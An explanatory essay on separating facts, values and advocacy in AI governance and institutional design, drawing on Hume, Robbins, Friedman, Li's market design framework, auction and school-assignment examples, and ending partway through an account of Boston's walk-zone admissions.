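# Separating empirical analysis from value judgement in research on AI governance and institutional design

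## Facts, values and advocacy: what is being separated

Researchers in AI governance, the field that studies the laws, norms and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence, disagree about whether one project or several should build the most advanced AI. Someone who favours a single project probably predicts that, with no rival close behind, it could stop for safety tests. They must also believe that safer development is worth giving one organisation so much power, and they may be writing in the hope that a legislature will adopt the plan. A critic could challenge the prediction with evidence about how monopolies behave, but that evidence would do much less to challenge the judgement about what safety is worth, and merely accusing the writer of campaigning would address neither.

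Economists and political scientists have tried for well over a century to separate facts, values and advocacy, often while working on institutional design, which means choosing the rules, bodies and powers under which people and organisations act. Setting up a single AI project would be institutional design on a very large scale.

### The terms

An empirical claim is a claim about what is, was or would be the case, which evidence could in principle support or refute. Economists also call such claims "positive". One example is "If the US government merged the country's leading AI developers, the merged project would spend a larger share of its computing power on safety research than the separate companies do now." This claim is empirical even though nobody has carried out the merger, so nobody can check the claim against a record. A claim is empirical because of the kind of thing that would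 settle it, whether or not it is true or anyone has good grounds for it, so even a wild guess about the year 2040 is empirical.

A value judgement is a claim about what is good, fair, acceptable or worth its downsides. An example is "A somewhat lower chance of catastrophe is worth giving one organisation power that no rival could check." Two people could agree on every forecast about the merged project and still disagree about this claim.

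Normative analysis is reasoned argument about values, and it does not require advocating any policy. For example, someone might write, "If people have a claim to a say in decisions that could kill them, then a national AI project owes some form of representation to people abroad." This sentence derives a consequence from a principle without asking anyone to create or block a project. The writer may not hold the principle, and may go on to argue that it is wrong because the consequence is absurd.

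Advocacy is trying to get governments or companies to adopt a particular policy, as in "Congress should pass the national AI project bill before the summer recess." Advocates often use moral language, but they don't have to. Suppose a campaigner for a merged project publishes an accurate list of occasions on which competing developers cut their safety tests short, but leaves out the occasions on which one developer found a dangerous flaw in a rival's model. Readers would come away with a distorted picture of what competition does, and they could notice the omission only if they already knew about those cases. Wanting a good law to pass is not improper, and some advocates present the evidence against their position in full. Advocacy does harm when readers mistake a one-sided case for a balanced review of the evidence.

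Empirical claims and value judgements are statements that differ in content, whereas normative analysis and advocacy are activities. A person can use the same true sentence in a lecture and in a campaign.

A conditional recommendation is advice of the form "if you want X, and accept Y, choose Z". An adviser might say, "If you want to stop developers racing each other past their safety tests, and you accept that one organisation will hold unusual power, choose a single project." Someone who cares more about dispersing power than about stopping the racing can agree with this advice and still choose several projects. Most of the adviser's claims are empirical, namely that a single project would stop the racing and that it would concentrate power. The adviser leaves the decision-maker to judge whether stopping the racing is worth that concentration of power.

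### Hume's gap between "is" and "ought"

The Scottish philosopher David Hume remarked in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality tend to start with statements about what is the case and then, without warning, draw conclusions about what ought to be. He asked them to explain the step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant reading in the twentieth century was that nobody can validly infer an "ought" from premises that contain only "is". The philosopher R. M. Hare and others call this principle "Hume's Law".

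Policy arguments break the rule all the time, usually by leaving a premise out. Someone writes that a merger of the leading AI developers would lower the chance of a catastrophic accident, and that the government should therefore merge them. Written in full, the argument runs:

1. Merging the leading AI developers into one project would lower the chance of a catastrophic accident.
2. A government ought to take any step that lowers the chance of a catastrophic accident.
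3. So the government ought to merge the leading AI developers into one project.

The second premise contains the value judgement, and authors rarely write it down. When written down, it looks far too strong, since "any step" would include banning computers. The author will want to weaken it, perhaps to "a government ought to take such a step if the benefit outweighs the harm". But then the conclusion follows only with a further premise about the harm a merger would do. That premise has an empirical part (how much power would the project gain, and how would its leaders use it?) and an evaluative part (how bad would that be?).

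An opponent can accept the first premise and still argue against the merger. The merger would create an organisation that nobody else could check, and a government ought never to create such an organisation, so it ought not to merge the developers. Both sides' factual premises could be true. Inferring facts from values also fails. Even if a single project would be unjust, that would not show whether it would be safer.

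Scholars dispute how much Hume meant by the passage. Some interpreters, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, take him to deny that moral judgements state facts at all. Others think he was making a narrower point, that first acquiring moral ideas requires feeling as well as reasoning. On that reading, a person who already has those ideas may draw moral conclusions from facts, as Hume often did. Francis Snare pointed out that, on the standard reading, Hume has to assume that no purely factual statement is already evaluative, and he gives no argument for this. That matters for words like "safe" and "legitimate", which describe and evaluate at once.

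The American philosopher John Searle offered a well-known counterexample to Hume's Law. He argued that from the fact that Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars, it follows that Jones ought to pay. A defender of the law can reply that this works only for people who already accept that promises bind. The policy argument above does not depend on who is right, because it requires only that people who agree about accident risk can disagree about the merger without contradicting themselves.

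### How economists took up the distinction

Economists such as John Stuart Mill were separating facts from ideals by the 1830s. In 1891 John Neville Keynes, the father of John Maynard Keynes, drew the three-part distinction that later writers kept returning to. A positive science establishes what is, a normative science discusses criteria of what ought to be, and an art is a system of rules for reaching a given end. In his example of interest on loans, the positive questions are why borrowers pay interest and what fixes the rate. The normative questions are whether they ought to pay it and what rate would be fair. The question for the art is how a government could best bring the actual rate closer to the fair one.

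Keynes's reasons for keeping the inquiries apart were mostly practical. An economist who wants to know what determines wages under competition will do the job worse if the same discussion also has to establish whether those wages are fair. Economists could also hope to agree about facts sooner than about ideals, and a dispute such as socialism against individualism would stall the subject if they took it up at the start. Keynes also worried about readers. Because theorists assumed that buyers and sellers act from self-interest, the public took them to be recommending selfishness.

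In *The Relationship Between Normative and Positive Economics in Keynes, Friedman and Popper*, Badiei (2020) stresses that Keynes separated positive from normative economics but gave them the same standing, because he counted ethics as a science alongside logic. Badiei contrasts him with a line of thinkers from Mill to Lionel Robbins who also separate facts from values but deny that anyone can study values scientifically. Badiei blames that second version, rather than the distinction itself, for pushing normative work to the margins of economics.

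The British economist Robbins (1932), drawing on the sociologist Max Weber, defined economics as the study of how people use scarce means that have alternative uses. He concluded that economics is "entirely neutral between ends". He imagined a preacher converting a community of pleasure-seekers to asceticism. The rent of vineyards falls, the rent of quarries that supply church masonry rises, and the economist analyses both changes with the same tools. An economist can also show that a tariff on wheat leaves consumers poorer. But if citizens want the tariff to secure their food in wartime, the economist may call it uneconomical only if it achieves that end at a needless sacrifice.

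Robbins held that applied economics consists of statements of the form "If you want to do this, then you must do that", an early version of the conditional recommendation. He thought its main use was to let people choose with full awareness of what they were giving up, and to show them when two of their aims were incompatible. For example, he argued that a country cannot keep both its prices and its exchange rate stable when conditions are changing at different speeds in different currency areas.

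Many economists of Robbins's day treated it as a fact that moving income from rich to poor raises total satisfaction, because an extra pound means more to a poor person. Robbins replied that no test can compare one person's satisfaction with another's, so the argument rests on a value judgement, the convention that people have an equal capacity to enjoy income. He accepted this convention as a basis for policy but objected to calling it science.

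Robbins went on to claim that economics and ethics can have no closer association than "mere juxtaposition". Mongin (2018) argues that the two usual arguments for this, neutrality between ends and Hume's principle, are essentially unrelated to so strong a conclusion. That seems right, since Hume's principle governs which conclusions follow from which premises, and economists can still reason about fairness as long as they keep the value premises in view. Robbins may also have been less strict than his reputation suggests. Colander, in *What Was “It” that Robbins Was Defining?*, argues that he wanted value judgements out of the science of economics but thought the applied branch, which he called political economy, had to include them. Robbins wrote that economists ought to think long and hard about ethics, just as botanists may have views on the layout of gardens.

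### Friedman's hypothesis

Robbins believed that disagreements about means are more likely to be resolved than disagreements about ends, though he did not say which kind is more common. He suggested that a committee of Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation would never agree on a document about the morality of lending at interest. The same committee might produce a majority report on the effects of state regulation of the discount rate, "with Lenin perhaps dissenting".

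In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, an essay first published in 1953, the American economist Milton Friedman (1966) ventured that differences over economic policy among "disinterested citizens" in the Western world, especially the United States, come mostly from different predictions and only to a lesser extent from different basic values. His main example was the minimum wage. He wrote that supporters and opponents both want everyone to earn a living wage. Supporters predict that a legal minimum reduces poverty, while opponents predict that it puts enough people out of work to increase it. Better economics could in principle remove the disagreement.

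Robbins had used the same example to make the opposite point. He took it as settled theory that a wage held above its market level causes unemployment, and concluded that a society might still reasonably want a minimum wage if it thought the gain worth the loss. He therefore saw a dispute over values in which the facts were known, whereas Friedman saw a dispute over facts among people who shared values. Deciding which of them was right requires evidence about the people actually arguing over the minimum wage, and their definitions of economics cannot settle the question.

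Friedman called his judgement that disagreements about economic policy come mainly from different predictions a "positive" statement, one that people should accept or reject on the evidence. To test it, researchers could ask people who disagree about a policy what they expect it to do and, separately, how much they care about each result, then give them all the same good evidence about its effects. Friedman's account fits that dispute if their verdicts converge along with their forecasts, but not if they still disagree about the policy once their forecasts have converged. Researchers have since gathered evidence on when disputes depend on facts, though a correlation between people's forecasts and their values is hard to interpret, since people may adjust either one to suit the other. Friedman remarked that laymen and experts alike are tempted to shape their factual conclusions to fit what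 they already want.

There are other reasons to be cautious about Friedman's hypothesis. It is unclear who counts as a "disinterested" citizen, and if the word excludes everyone with a stake or a strong commitment, the hypothesis becomes much easier to satisfy. Badiei adds that factual knowledge helps people reach their goals but does not determine what those goals should be, so progress in positive economics is necessary but not sufficient for resolving policy disputes. Friedman's optimism also depended on evidence eventually arriving. He conceded that even in economics the weeding-out of bad hypotheses is "slow and difficult", because researchers can seldom run the experiment they need. Researchers cannot study how earlier single projects to build artificial general intelligence turned out, because there have been none. Most people arguing over one project or several may well want much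 the same things and differ in what they expect. The dispute would then be factual in Friedman's sense, but it could still last for a long time.

### The two parts of AI governance

AI governance researchers make the same distinction within their own field. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) distinguish an empirical approach, which aims to map and explain existing arrangements, from a normative approach, which aims to develop standards for such arrangements and apply them. An informal definition of AI governance that circulates among AI safety researchers also has a descriptive part, about the institutions that shape developers' incentives, and a normative part, about how to navigate the arrival of advanced AI.

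Empirical researchers might count AI governance initiatives or sort them by type. Tallberg and colleagues cite a Council of Europe inventory for 2015 to 2021 that lists 154 initiatives from national authorities and 166 from international organisations. Some rules cover AI in general, as the OECD's 2019 principles do, while others cover a single application, such as autonomous weapons. They may be binding law, recommendations or codes of conduct. Authority may lie with one central institution, as it does with the World Trade Organization in trade, or with many overlapping ones, which is how Tallberg and colleagues describe AI. To explain the pattern, researchers ask whose power and interests produced it, and what part ideas and private companies played.

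They use "centralised" to describe regulators. In the debate about one project or several, a *centralised project* means that only one project in a country or bloc trains the most advanced models. There could be one strong regulator and a dozen developers, or a single developer and no effective regulator.

The normative questions concern procedure (whether the people affected by the rules have a fair part in making them) and outcome (whether the rules distribute benefits and harms justly). Tallberg and colleagues ask how far emerging arrangements meet even minimal standards of democracy and fairness. Answering that question requires normative argument to justify the standards and empirical research to find out who took part in making the rules.

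They also complained in 2023 that most existing scholarship on global AI governance was descriptive or policy-oriented, with little theory of either kind. Policy-oriented work fits Keynes's third category, the art of reaching a given end, better than it fits a two-part scheme. One example is *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. It sets out a few scenarios for how states might respond to advanced AI and lists about 400 technical and institutional questions that bear on them. The end is in the title, so readers can see the team's value premise at once. Hardly anyone favours extinction, but people differ a great deal over how much liberty, growth or national advantage they would give up to make it less likely, and any recommendation drawn from this research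 would need a premise about that as well.

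## How economists divide the work: designs, consequences and evaluations

Mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out which rules would bring about a given result, also starts from an end that somebody has already chosen. Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, his Nobel prize lecture, called it the "engineering" side of economic theory. Most theorists forecast the results of existing institutions, but a mechanism designer asks whether any rules could produce the chosen result when the people living under them know things the designer doesn't and have aims of their own.

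Maskin's example is an energy authority that must pick one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Alice cares mainly about convenience and Bob about safety. Their rankings of the fuels also depend on whether the two of them put more weight on the present or on the future, which they know and the authority does not. The authority wants a fuel that each of them ranks first or second. That fuel is oil if they put more weight on the present and gas if they put more weight on the future. Simply asking them fails. Alice prefers gas to oil in both situations, so she will always answer "the future", and Bob, who always prefers oil to gas, will always answer "the present". Maskin has Alice choose a row and Bob a column of this table, at the same moment:

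| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | oil | coal |
| **Bottom** | nuclear | gas |

When the present matters more, Bob does better with Left whatever Alice picks, and Alice's best response to Left is Top, so they get oil. When the future matters more, Alice does better with Bottom whatever Bob picks, and Bob's best response to Bottom is Right, so they get gas. The authority achieves its aim without being told which situation applies.

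The proof takes the authority's aim as given. Someone who thinks safety concerns should outweigh a preference for convenience would give the designer a different aim, and the designer would have to look for a different table.

### Li's model

The economist Shengwu Li (2017), in *Ethics and Market Design*, asked how much of the ethical work designers should take on themselves. Market design applies this kind of reasoning to real rules for trading and matching, such as spectrum auctions, kidney exchanges and the assignment of children to schools. Li begins with a model that has four parts:

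- *D* is the set of feasible designs.
- *C* is the set of consequences.
- *f*: *D* → *C* gives the consequence of each design.
- *v*: *C* → *J* gives a verdict on each consequence, where *J* is the set of possible verdicts, such as "desirable" or "morally forbidden".

The function *f* maps each design to its consequence, and *v* maps each consequence to an evaluation, so the evaluation of a design *d* is *v*(*f*(*d*)). A consequence here is a full description of what the design does to the world. For a market in carbon permits, it includes the temperature of the earth in two thousand years. Claims about *f* are empirical or mathematical, and claims about *v* are value judgements.

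Li proposes, as a first approximation, that market designers should study how designs lead to consequences (*f*) and leave the evaluation of those consequences (*v*) to policymakers, stakeholders and ethicists. One reason is comparative advantage. Designers have good tools for tracing cause and effect in complicated markets but no special skill at moral problems, whereas policymakers often answer to the people affected, and ethicists have had training and time to reflect on such problems.

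Another reason is that nobody knows when, if ever, the moral questions will be settled. Li cites a survey of 99 leading philosophy departments in which 24% of respondents accepted consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong, and 26% accepted deontology, the view that some duties hold regardless of the consequences. Li thinks market designers can work without waiting for philosophers to agree, as engineers did when they built bridges.

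Advisers also have to serve people with different values. A policymaker who rejects the adviser's moral theory has no reason to accept a recommendation that depends on it, and one who shares the theory may still have to defend the decision to a public that does not. Li adds that people will find a claim about what a market does more believable when it isn't tied to a moral doctrine.

Some apparent disagreements about *v* also turn out to be about *f*. Li imagines a layperson who calls a market in kidneys exploitative because she expects low prices and expects only poor people to sell. She might change her mind if the price were high, every sale came with health insurance and well-off people sold too.

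Economists have tested how many people would change their view of a policy because of its consequences. *Paying for Kidneys* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2019), a randomised survey of 2,666 Americans, found strongly polarised opinion on paying donors. About 18% of respondents would switch to favouring payment if it raised the number of transplants by enough. The rest either already supported payment or objected to it however many transplants it added. The questions were hypothetical, and people may react differently to real evidence that arrives slowly and that opponents dispute.

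*Efficiency-Morality Trade-Offs in Repugnant Transactions*, by Elias, Lacetera and Macis, reports an earlier choice experiment in which the median respondent would accept payments by a public agency if they raised the yearly kidney supply by six percentage points. For private sales the rise had to be thirty points, a difference the researchers attribute to concerns about fairness. A forecast of the number of kidneys would therefore leave out something that respondents considered in reaching their verdicts.

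### Intermediate judgements

Li's fuller model adds a step for features such as fairness. Between consequences and verdicts it places a set *I* of intermediate judgements, which are precise statements of how a design scores on something morally relevant:

- *f*: *D* → *C* still gives the consequence of each design.
- *g*: *D* × *C* → *I* takes a design together with its consequence and gives the intermediate judgements that are true of them.
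- *v*: *I* → *J* turns those intermediate judgements into an overall verdict.

An intermediate judgement might be "This design maximises welfare and respects individual liberty, but does not preserve privacy", while an overall judgement might be "All things considered, we should adopt this design". Li wants market designers to study *f* and *g* and leave *v* open. Li thinks they should learn enough ethics to know which features matter under the reasonable moral theories, and then define those features precisely without choosing among the theories. Li calls this informed neutrality.

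Designers have to work on *g* because policymakers often cannot say exactly what they want. Li illustrates this with an imagined conversation about an auction in which one bidder, A, is likely to value the item more than the other, B. A rule that favours B, for example by requiring A to bid $110 to beat B's $100, would make A bid harder and so raise revenue. The policymaker, Solomon, says that this seems unfair. His adviser, Isaiah, answers that the rule is unfair in two senses, because it treats equal bids unequally and because A would rather be in B's position. But it also brings the two bidders' expected gains closer together, and in that sense it is fairer than treating them alike. Isaiah leaves Solomon to decide which kind of fairness he meant.

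The idea that an economist can work out what a value implies without holding it predates Li's paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* quotes Paul Samuelson, who wrote in 1947 that economists may legitimately examine the consequences of value judgements "whether or not they are shared by the theorist".

### A trade-off in numbers

Suppose a seller has one item, which is worth nothing to the seller if unsold. Two buyers each value it at some amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely and neither buyer's value depending on the other's. The seller runs a second-price auction, in which the higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid. Buyers have no reason to bid anything but their true value, because a buyer's own bid affects whether they win but not what they pay if they do.

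The buyer with the higher value gets the item and pays the lower of the two values. The lower value averages 1/3, which is the expected revenue. The higher value averages 2/3, which is the expected value realised, meaning the worth of the item to whoever ends up with it.

Now let the seller set a reserve price of 1/2, below which the item stays unsold. There are three cases:

1. Both values are below 1/2, which happens a quarter of the time. Nobody gets the item, and revenue and value realised are both 0.
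2. One value is above 1/2 and the other below, which happens half the time. The winner pays 1/2 and values the item at 3/4 on average.
3. Both values are above 1/2, which happens a quarter of the time. The price averages 2/3 and the winner's value averages 5/6.

Expected revenue is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 5/12. Expected value realised is 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 5/6 = 7/12. The revenue figures are standard. Kesselheim and Heuser's *Algorithmic Game Theory* (2026), a set of university exercises, asks students to derive the 1/3, and WordDisk's *Bayesian optimal mechanism* gives 5/12 as the highest expected revenue the seller can achieve. That maximum holds as long as buyers already know their own values and are free to stay away.

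For any reserve price *r*, the same reasoning gives revenue of 1/3 + *r*² − (4/3)*r*³ and value realised of (2/3)(1 − *r*³). The buyers' gain is the value realised minus the revenue.

| Reserve price | Expected revenue | Expected value realised | Buyers' expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 (0.333) | 2/3 (0.667) | 1/3 (0.333) |
| 1/4 | 3/8 (0.375) | 21/32 (0.656) | 9/32 (0.281) |
| 1/2 | 5/12 (0.417) | 7/12 (0.583) | 1/6 (0.167) |
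| 3/4 | 1/3 (0.333) | 37/96 (0.385) | 5/96 (0.052) |

An economist can rule out a reserve of 3/4 without knowing much about anyone's values. It raises no more revenue than having no reserve and wastes far more of the item's value, so only someone who wanted to keep the item away from buyers would choose it. The table also shows that a reserve of 1/4, which a seller might not have considered, captures half of the available extra revenue while losing an eighth as much value as a reserve of 1/2.

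The calculation doesn't determine whether no reserve or a reserve of 1/2 is better. Adding the reserve gives the seller an extra 1/12, while the buyers lose 1/6 between them. If those were the only two options and only gains to the parties mattered, a policymaker should choose the reserve only if a pound to the seller counts for more than two pounds to the buyers. This conditional recommendation may help policymakers see what they would be committing themselves to, but it doesn't settle whether a pound to the seller should count for that much.

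They may also object to thinking about it this way. In Li's dialogue a second adviser, Jeremy, wants to settle the exchange rate between a dollar for the seller and a dollar for the buyers before going further, and Solomon has no idea where to begin. Isaiah points out that someone can care about revenue for other reasons. For example, the seller may have worked hard to make the item and deserve to be paid for it.

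Even the column for value realised depends on a moral assumption if it is used to measure the social good, because it counts a pound of willingness to pay the same whoever offers it. A rich buyer who wants the item slightly may outbid a poor buyer who needs it badly.

### A demand that nobody can meet

Analysis sometimes shows that a set of aims cannot all be achieved. *School Choice*, a 2003 paper by Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, gives an example credited to the economist Alvin Roth. There are three students, here called Ann, Ben and Cora, and three schools, North, South and West, with one place each. The law sets each school's priority order, perhaps based on which students live nearby or have a sibling there.

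| Student | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | South | North | West |
| Ben | North | South | West |
| Cora | North | South | West |

| School | Highest priority | Next | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Ann | Cora | Ben |
| South | Ben | Ann | Cora |
| West | Ben | Ann | Cora |

An assignment respects priorities if no student misses out on a school they prefer while someone with lower priority there has a place. Ann has the highest priority at North, so she must get either North or the one school she prefers to it, South. Ben has the highest priority at South, so he must get either South or the one school he prefers to it, North. Ann and Ben therefore take North and South between them, and Cora goes to West.

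If Ann gets South and Ben gets North, both have their first choice. But Cora prefers North to West and has higher priority at North than Ben, so this assignment fails the test. The only assignment that passes sends Ann to North, Ben to South and Cora to West. Ann and Ben would both prefer to swap, and the swap would leave Cora at West.

Economists call a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off a Pareto improvement. An arrangement is Pareto efficient if no such change is possible. In this example, the only assignment that respects priorities is not Pareto efficient, so no assignment rule can guarantee both properties.

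Suppose a school board member insists that the city has a duty to guarantee both. Li uses the principle that "ought" implies "can", which he takes from Kant, to show that this is a mistake:

1. If a city ought to guarantee something, it is able to guarantee it.
2. No city is able to guarantee that assignments will always be Pareto efficient and always respect priorities.
3. So it is not the case that a city ought to guarantee both.

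This does not break Hume's rule against deriving an "ought" from an "is", because the first premise is a philosophical principle about obligation and only the second comes from mathematics. The conclusion rules out a duty but does not establish what the city should do instead.

The city could still have a duty to respect priorities, to avoid waste, or to respect priorities and waste as little as possible within that limit. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez offer two rules. The first always respects priorities and does as well by the students as any such rule can. The second is always efficient. Under both, students do best by reporting their true preferences. The efficient rule treats a priority as something students can trade, so Ann gives Ben her claim on North in return for his claim on South. Someone who sees a priority as an entitlement against everyone lower on the list will say that this wrongs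 Cora. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez leave it to policymakers to decide whether priorities are entitlements of this kind, and note that Turkish law already requires university places to follow priority.

The result also depends on what the analyst holds fixed. The proof shows that the board member's demand is impossible for any city that takes its places and priorities as given. If North had a second place, Ann could go to South and both Ben and Cora to North, and everyone would have their first choice. A city that could build a classroom should ask what it would cost before accepting that the demand can't be met.

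Maskin proved that some single aims cannot be achieved either. In a variant of the energy example, the two situations differ only in how Alice ranks her two least favourite fuels, coal and nuclear power, and the authority wants oil in the first situation and nuclear power in the second. No rules can achieve this, because any rules that lead to oil in the first situation will also lead to oil in the second. Gas is the only fuel Alice prefers to oil in either situation, and if she had a move that would get her gas, she would already have made it in the first. An adviser can tell the authority to give up this aim without judging whether it was a good one.

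### Where values enter the designer's work

Under the rough division of work, designers study only *f*, but they still need some idea of "good" to choose what to study. There are too many possible designs to trace the consequences of all of them, so researchers look where they expect to find something good. Li observes that few economists write papers about how to minimise welfare. He says researchers should state their criteria, because otherwise they will fall back on familiar ones such as revenue or efficiency.

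I think this answer is right but incomplete. Stating the criteria shows readers what the researcher was looking for, but not necessarily what the researcher missed. For example, the auction table above has no column for privacy. According to Li, a seller who wanted to keep the winner's value secret would have to use a kind of ascending auction, which costs more to run because people can't bid at different times. A seller who read only the table would not learn about this trade-off. Similarly, readers of a study comparing one AGI project with several will not learn about arrangements that its writers left out.

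Procedures may also matter apart from their consequences. Li thinks that even if a university could perfectly predict which courses its students would choose and assign them those courses, it would still be worth letting them choose. The first model can't represent this, because *v* takes only consequences as input. In the fuller model, *g* also takes the design as input, so the evaluation can depend on whether students choose their own courses. Li also mentions Amartya Sen's alternative, which is to describe consequences fully enough to include how they came about.

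People who run institutions seem to value procedures for more than their effect on who gets what. In *Minimalist Market Design*, Sönmez (2023) discusses England's 2007 reform of school admissions, which required rules under which parents cannot gain by misstating their preferences. The Education Secretary, Alan Johnson, complained that the old system had forced many parents to play an "admissions game". Sönmez takes this to show that policymakers wanted honest reporting to be safe partly because of the values it promotes, and not only because it changes which children go to which schools. Politicians give reasons for many purposes, so one statement is fairly weak evidence of what they cared about.

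Designers make further judgements when they turn an ordinary word into a definition. Li asks them to do this "without doing too much violence" to the word's ordinary meaning, and mathematics cannot determine how much is too much. A designer who defined "exploitation" as a sale below the market price would find none in a market where desperate people sell at the going rate. Li's practice of offering several definitions, as Isaiah does with fairness, reduces the problem because a policymaker can reject them all and ask for another.

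Informed neutrality is neutrality between *reasonable* ethical positions, so applying it requires deciding which positions are reasonable. Li admits this is difficult and borrows a rough test from the political philosopher John Rawls. A reasonable view organises recognised values coherently, ranks and balances them, and changes in response to good reasons. Li also wants a criterion to survive sustained reflection, fit roughly with our intuitions, and matter to policymakers or stakeholders. Researchers can ask these groups whether it matters to them.

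Rawls's conditions are mostly about the form of a view, so a carefully worked-out racist doctrine might satisfy many of them. Such doctrines are excluded largely by the appeal to intuitions. Li notes with approval that researchers who study online platforms tend to regard racial discrimination as regrettable and do not treat racist preferences as equally worthy of satisfaction. I agree with them, but they are not being neutral, and Li does not say that they should be. Sönmez instead serves only "legitimate" objectives, meaning those that officials can discuss in public. This boundary is easier to apply, but it depends on what a given public will tolerate hearing. Hitzig's *The Normative Gap* uses the redesign of Boston's school system to examine how design work relates to theories of justice.

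### The Pareto criterion and preference satisfaction

A simpler alternative to informed neutrality is preference utilitarianism, which Li calls the default in economics. It holds that only people's welfare matters, that welfare consists in getting what one prefers, and that we should bring about as much welfare as possible. Li grants that this view is attractive because people often know what is good for them, their preferences are already in the economist's model, and maximising total welfare is a well-defined problem.

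Adding up people's satisfaction requires comparing one person's with another's, and Robbins said no test could make that comparison. Economists who share his worry use the Pareto criterion, under which a change is good if somebody gains and nobody loses. Hausman and McPherson (1998) describe this notion of efficiency, defined by preference satisfaction, as central to welfare economics. Because the criterion avoids comparisons between people, it often gives no answer. For example, it cannot rank the auction with no reserve against the auction with a reserve of 1/2, because the seller prefers one and the buyers prefer the other.

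Even where the criterion gives an answer, people can dispute it. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue that welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences, since people sometimes prefer things for other people's sake and sometimes want what is bad for them because of false beliefs. The criterion also ignores complaints like Cora's objection that someone with a weaker claim got the place she wanted. It favours the swap between Ann and Ben because Cora attends West either way.

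Li's examples of markets that trouble people have a similar structure. When a desperately poor person sells an asset at a fire-sale price, both the seller and the buyer gain, but many of us still think the buyer did something wrong. New York's Public Theater gives free performances of Shakespeare in Central Park, and some people pay others to queue in their place. Both sides are happy with the bargain, but it changes what was meant to be a gift from the city to its residents.

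### Hanson's "dealism"

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that economists' tools make a naive theory of morality, but says they don't need to be one. In *Dealism, Futarchy, and Hypocrisy*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he suggests thinking of policy discussions as attempts by people who want different things to reach a deal, with the help of shared advisers. Economists can help by finding the Pareto frontier, the set of options where nobody can get more of what they want without someone else getting less. Unlike preference utilitarianism, this view, which he calls dealism, doesn't claim that giving people what they want is morally good.

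The auction shows what such an adviser could do. Suppose the parties settle the rules before either buyer knows how much the item will be worth to them. The buyers expect to gain 1/3 between them without a reserve, but only 1/6 with a reserve of 1/2. They could offer the seller a fixed payment of 1/8, split equally between them, to drop the reserve. The seller would then expect 1/3 + 1/8 = 11/24 instead of 10/24, and the buyers would expect 1/3 − 1/8 = 5/24 instead of 4/24, so everyone would prefer this to the auction with a reserve. The adviser has found an option that neither side had proposed, without deciding how much a pound for the seller matters relative to a pound for the buyers.

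Any payment between 1/12 and 1/6 would also leave both sides better off, but the seller will want 1/6 and the buyers 1/12. Hanson acknowledges that choosing a point on the frontier remains "zero-sum". So the adviser can get the parties to the frontier but cannot tell them which point on it they should choose.

In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares economists to doctors, gardeners and hairstylists, who give useful advice without knowing much ethics. We assume that such advisers are trying to help us get what we want. He adds that being moral is one of the things people want, and that they sometimes give up some of it for other things.

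I think this describes the work of many consultants well, but advice on public policy less well. A gardener's client owns the garden, but someone who advises a government on pollution has to decide whether the people downwind, or people not yet born, are among the clients whose wants define the frontier. Hanson is right that economists in this role need not take on every possible client, but leaving people out changes which deals look good, and dealism gives the adviser no guidance on whom to include.

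The result also depends on how the adviser finds out what people want. Hanson infers it from their past choices. Cora's choices among schools would show that she prefers North to West, but not that she minds being passed over. If the adviser asked her about this and counted it as one of her wants, the swap would no longer be a change that harms nobody. Dealism can accommodate moral objections in this way, but the adviser then needs much the same information that Li wants designers to collect under *g*.

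Hanson has applied the same separation to government. Under futarchy, his proposed system, a political community would choose an explicit measure of the outcomes it wants and use betting markets to select the policies expected to raise that measure. In Li's notation, people would argue openly about *v* while bettors estimated *f*. Hanson thinks one of the strongest objections is that people prefer hypocrisy. They like to appear more moral than they are, and mixing facts with values makes that easier.

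The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Deal Delusion*, a post on the blog Bet On It, that dealism fails by its own practical standard. Nobody has adopted any of Hanson's unconventional deals, he writes, and people can often get what they want more effectively by persuading, moralising or bullying. Catholics would be baffled if the Pope tried to bargain with them over abortion, but millions listen when he calls it wrong. Caplan also suspects that Hanson holds dealism for moral reasons, because Hanson thinks it right to keep agreements and wrong to reject a reasonable offer.

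The first objection is an empirical claim about which methods work, and it counts against relying on deals alone. The second is weaker. Hanson may well have moral reasons for choosing this role, as a doctor may have moral reasons for practising medicine, but those reasons do not make the doctor's diagnoses moral claims.

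## Technical settings that carry value choices: school places and discount rates

Li's division of work, in which designers trace consequences and policymakers judge them, depends on people noticing which decisions need judging. In Boston, parents and officials argued on and off for more than a decade about how to balance neighbourhood schooling against wider choice. Nobody discussed the order in which a computer filled each school's seats, but that order cancelled nearly all the advantage the city thought it was giving local children.

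### Boston's walk zones

Boston had fought over school assignment since 1974, when a judge ordered the city to bus more than 17,000 students to desegregate its schools. In 1999 the school committee stopped using race to assign places. Some residents wanted a return to neighbourhood schools, while others wanted families to go on choosing among schools further away. The committee kept choice but reduced the priority for children living in a school's "walk zone", the area around it, from all of the school's seats to half. The superintendent hoped the split would satisfy both sides.

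By 2012, walk-zone children were getting about half of the seats at popular schools. They should have got more than half, because they had the reserved seats and could also compete for the open ones.

Suppose a school has 100 seats and reserves 50 of them for local children. 75 local children and 75 others apply. Each child draws a lottery number from 1 to 150, and the lowest numbers win. To give both groups similar luck, suppose the local children hold the odd numbers and the others hold the even ones.

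1. If the school has no reserve, numbers 1 to 100 get in. That makes 50 local children and 50 others.
2. If the school fills its reserved seats first, the 50 luckiest local children take them, with numbers from 1 to 99. The other 25 local children all have numbers above 100, so they lose every open seat to non-local children with numbers from 2 to 100. The school again admits 50 local children and 50 others.
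3. If the school fills its open seats first, numbers 1 to 50 win them, which makes 25 local children and 25 others. The 50 remaining local children then take the reserved seats. The school admits 75 local children and 25 others.

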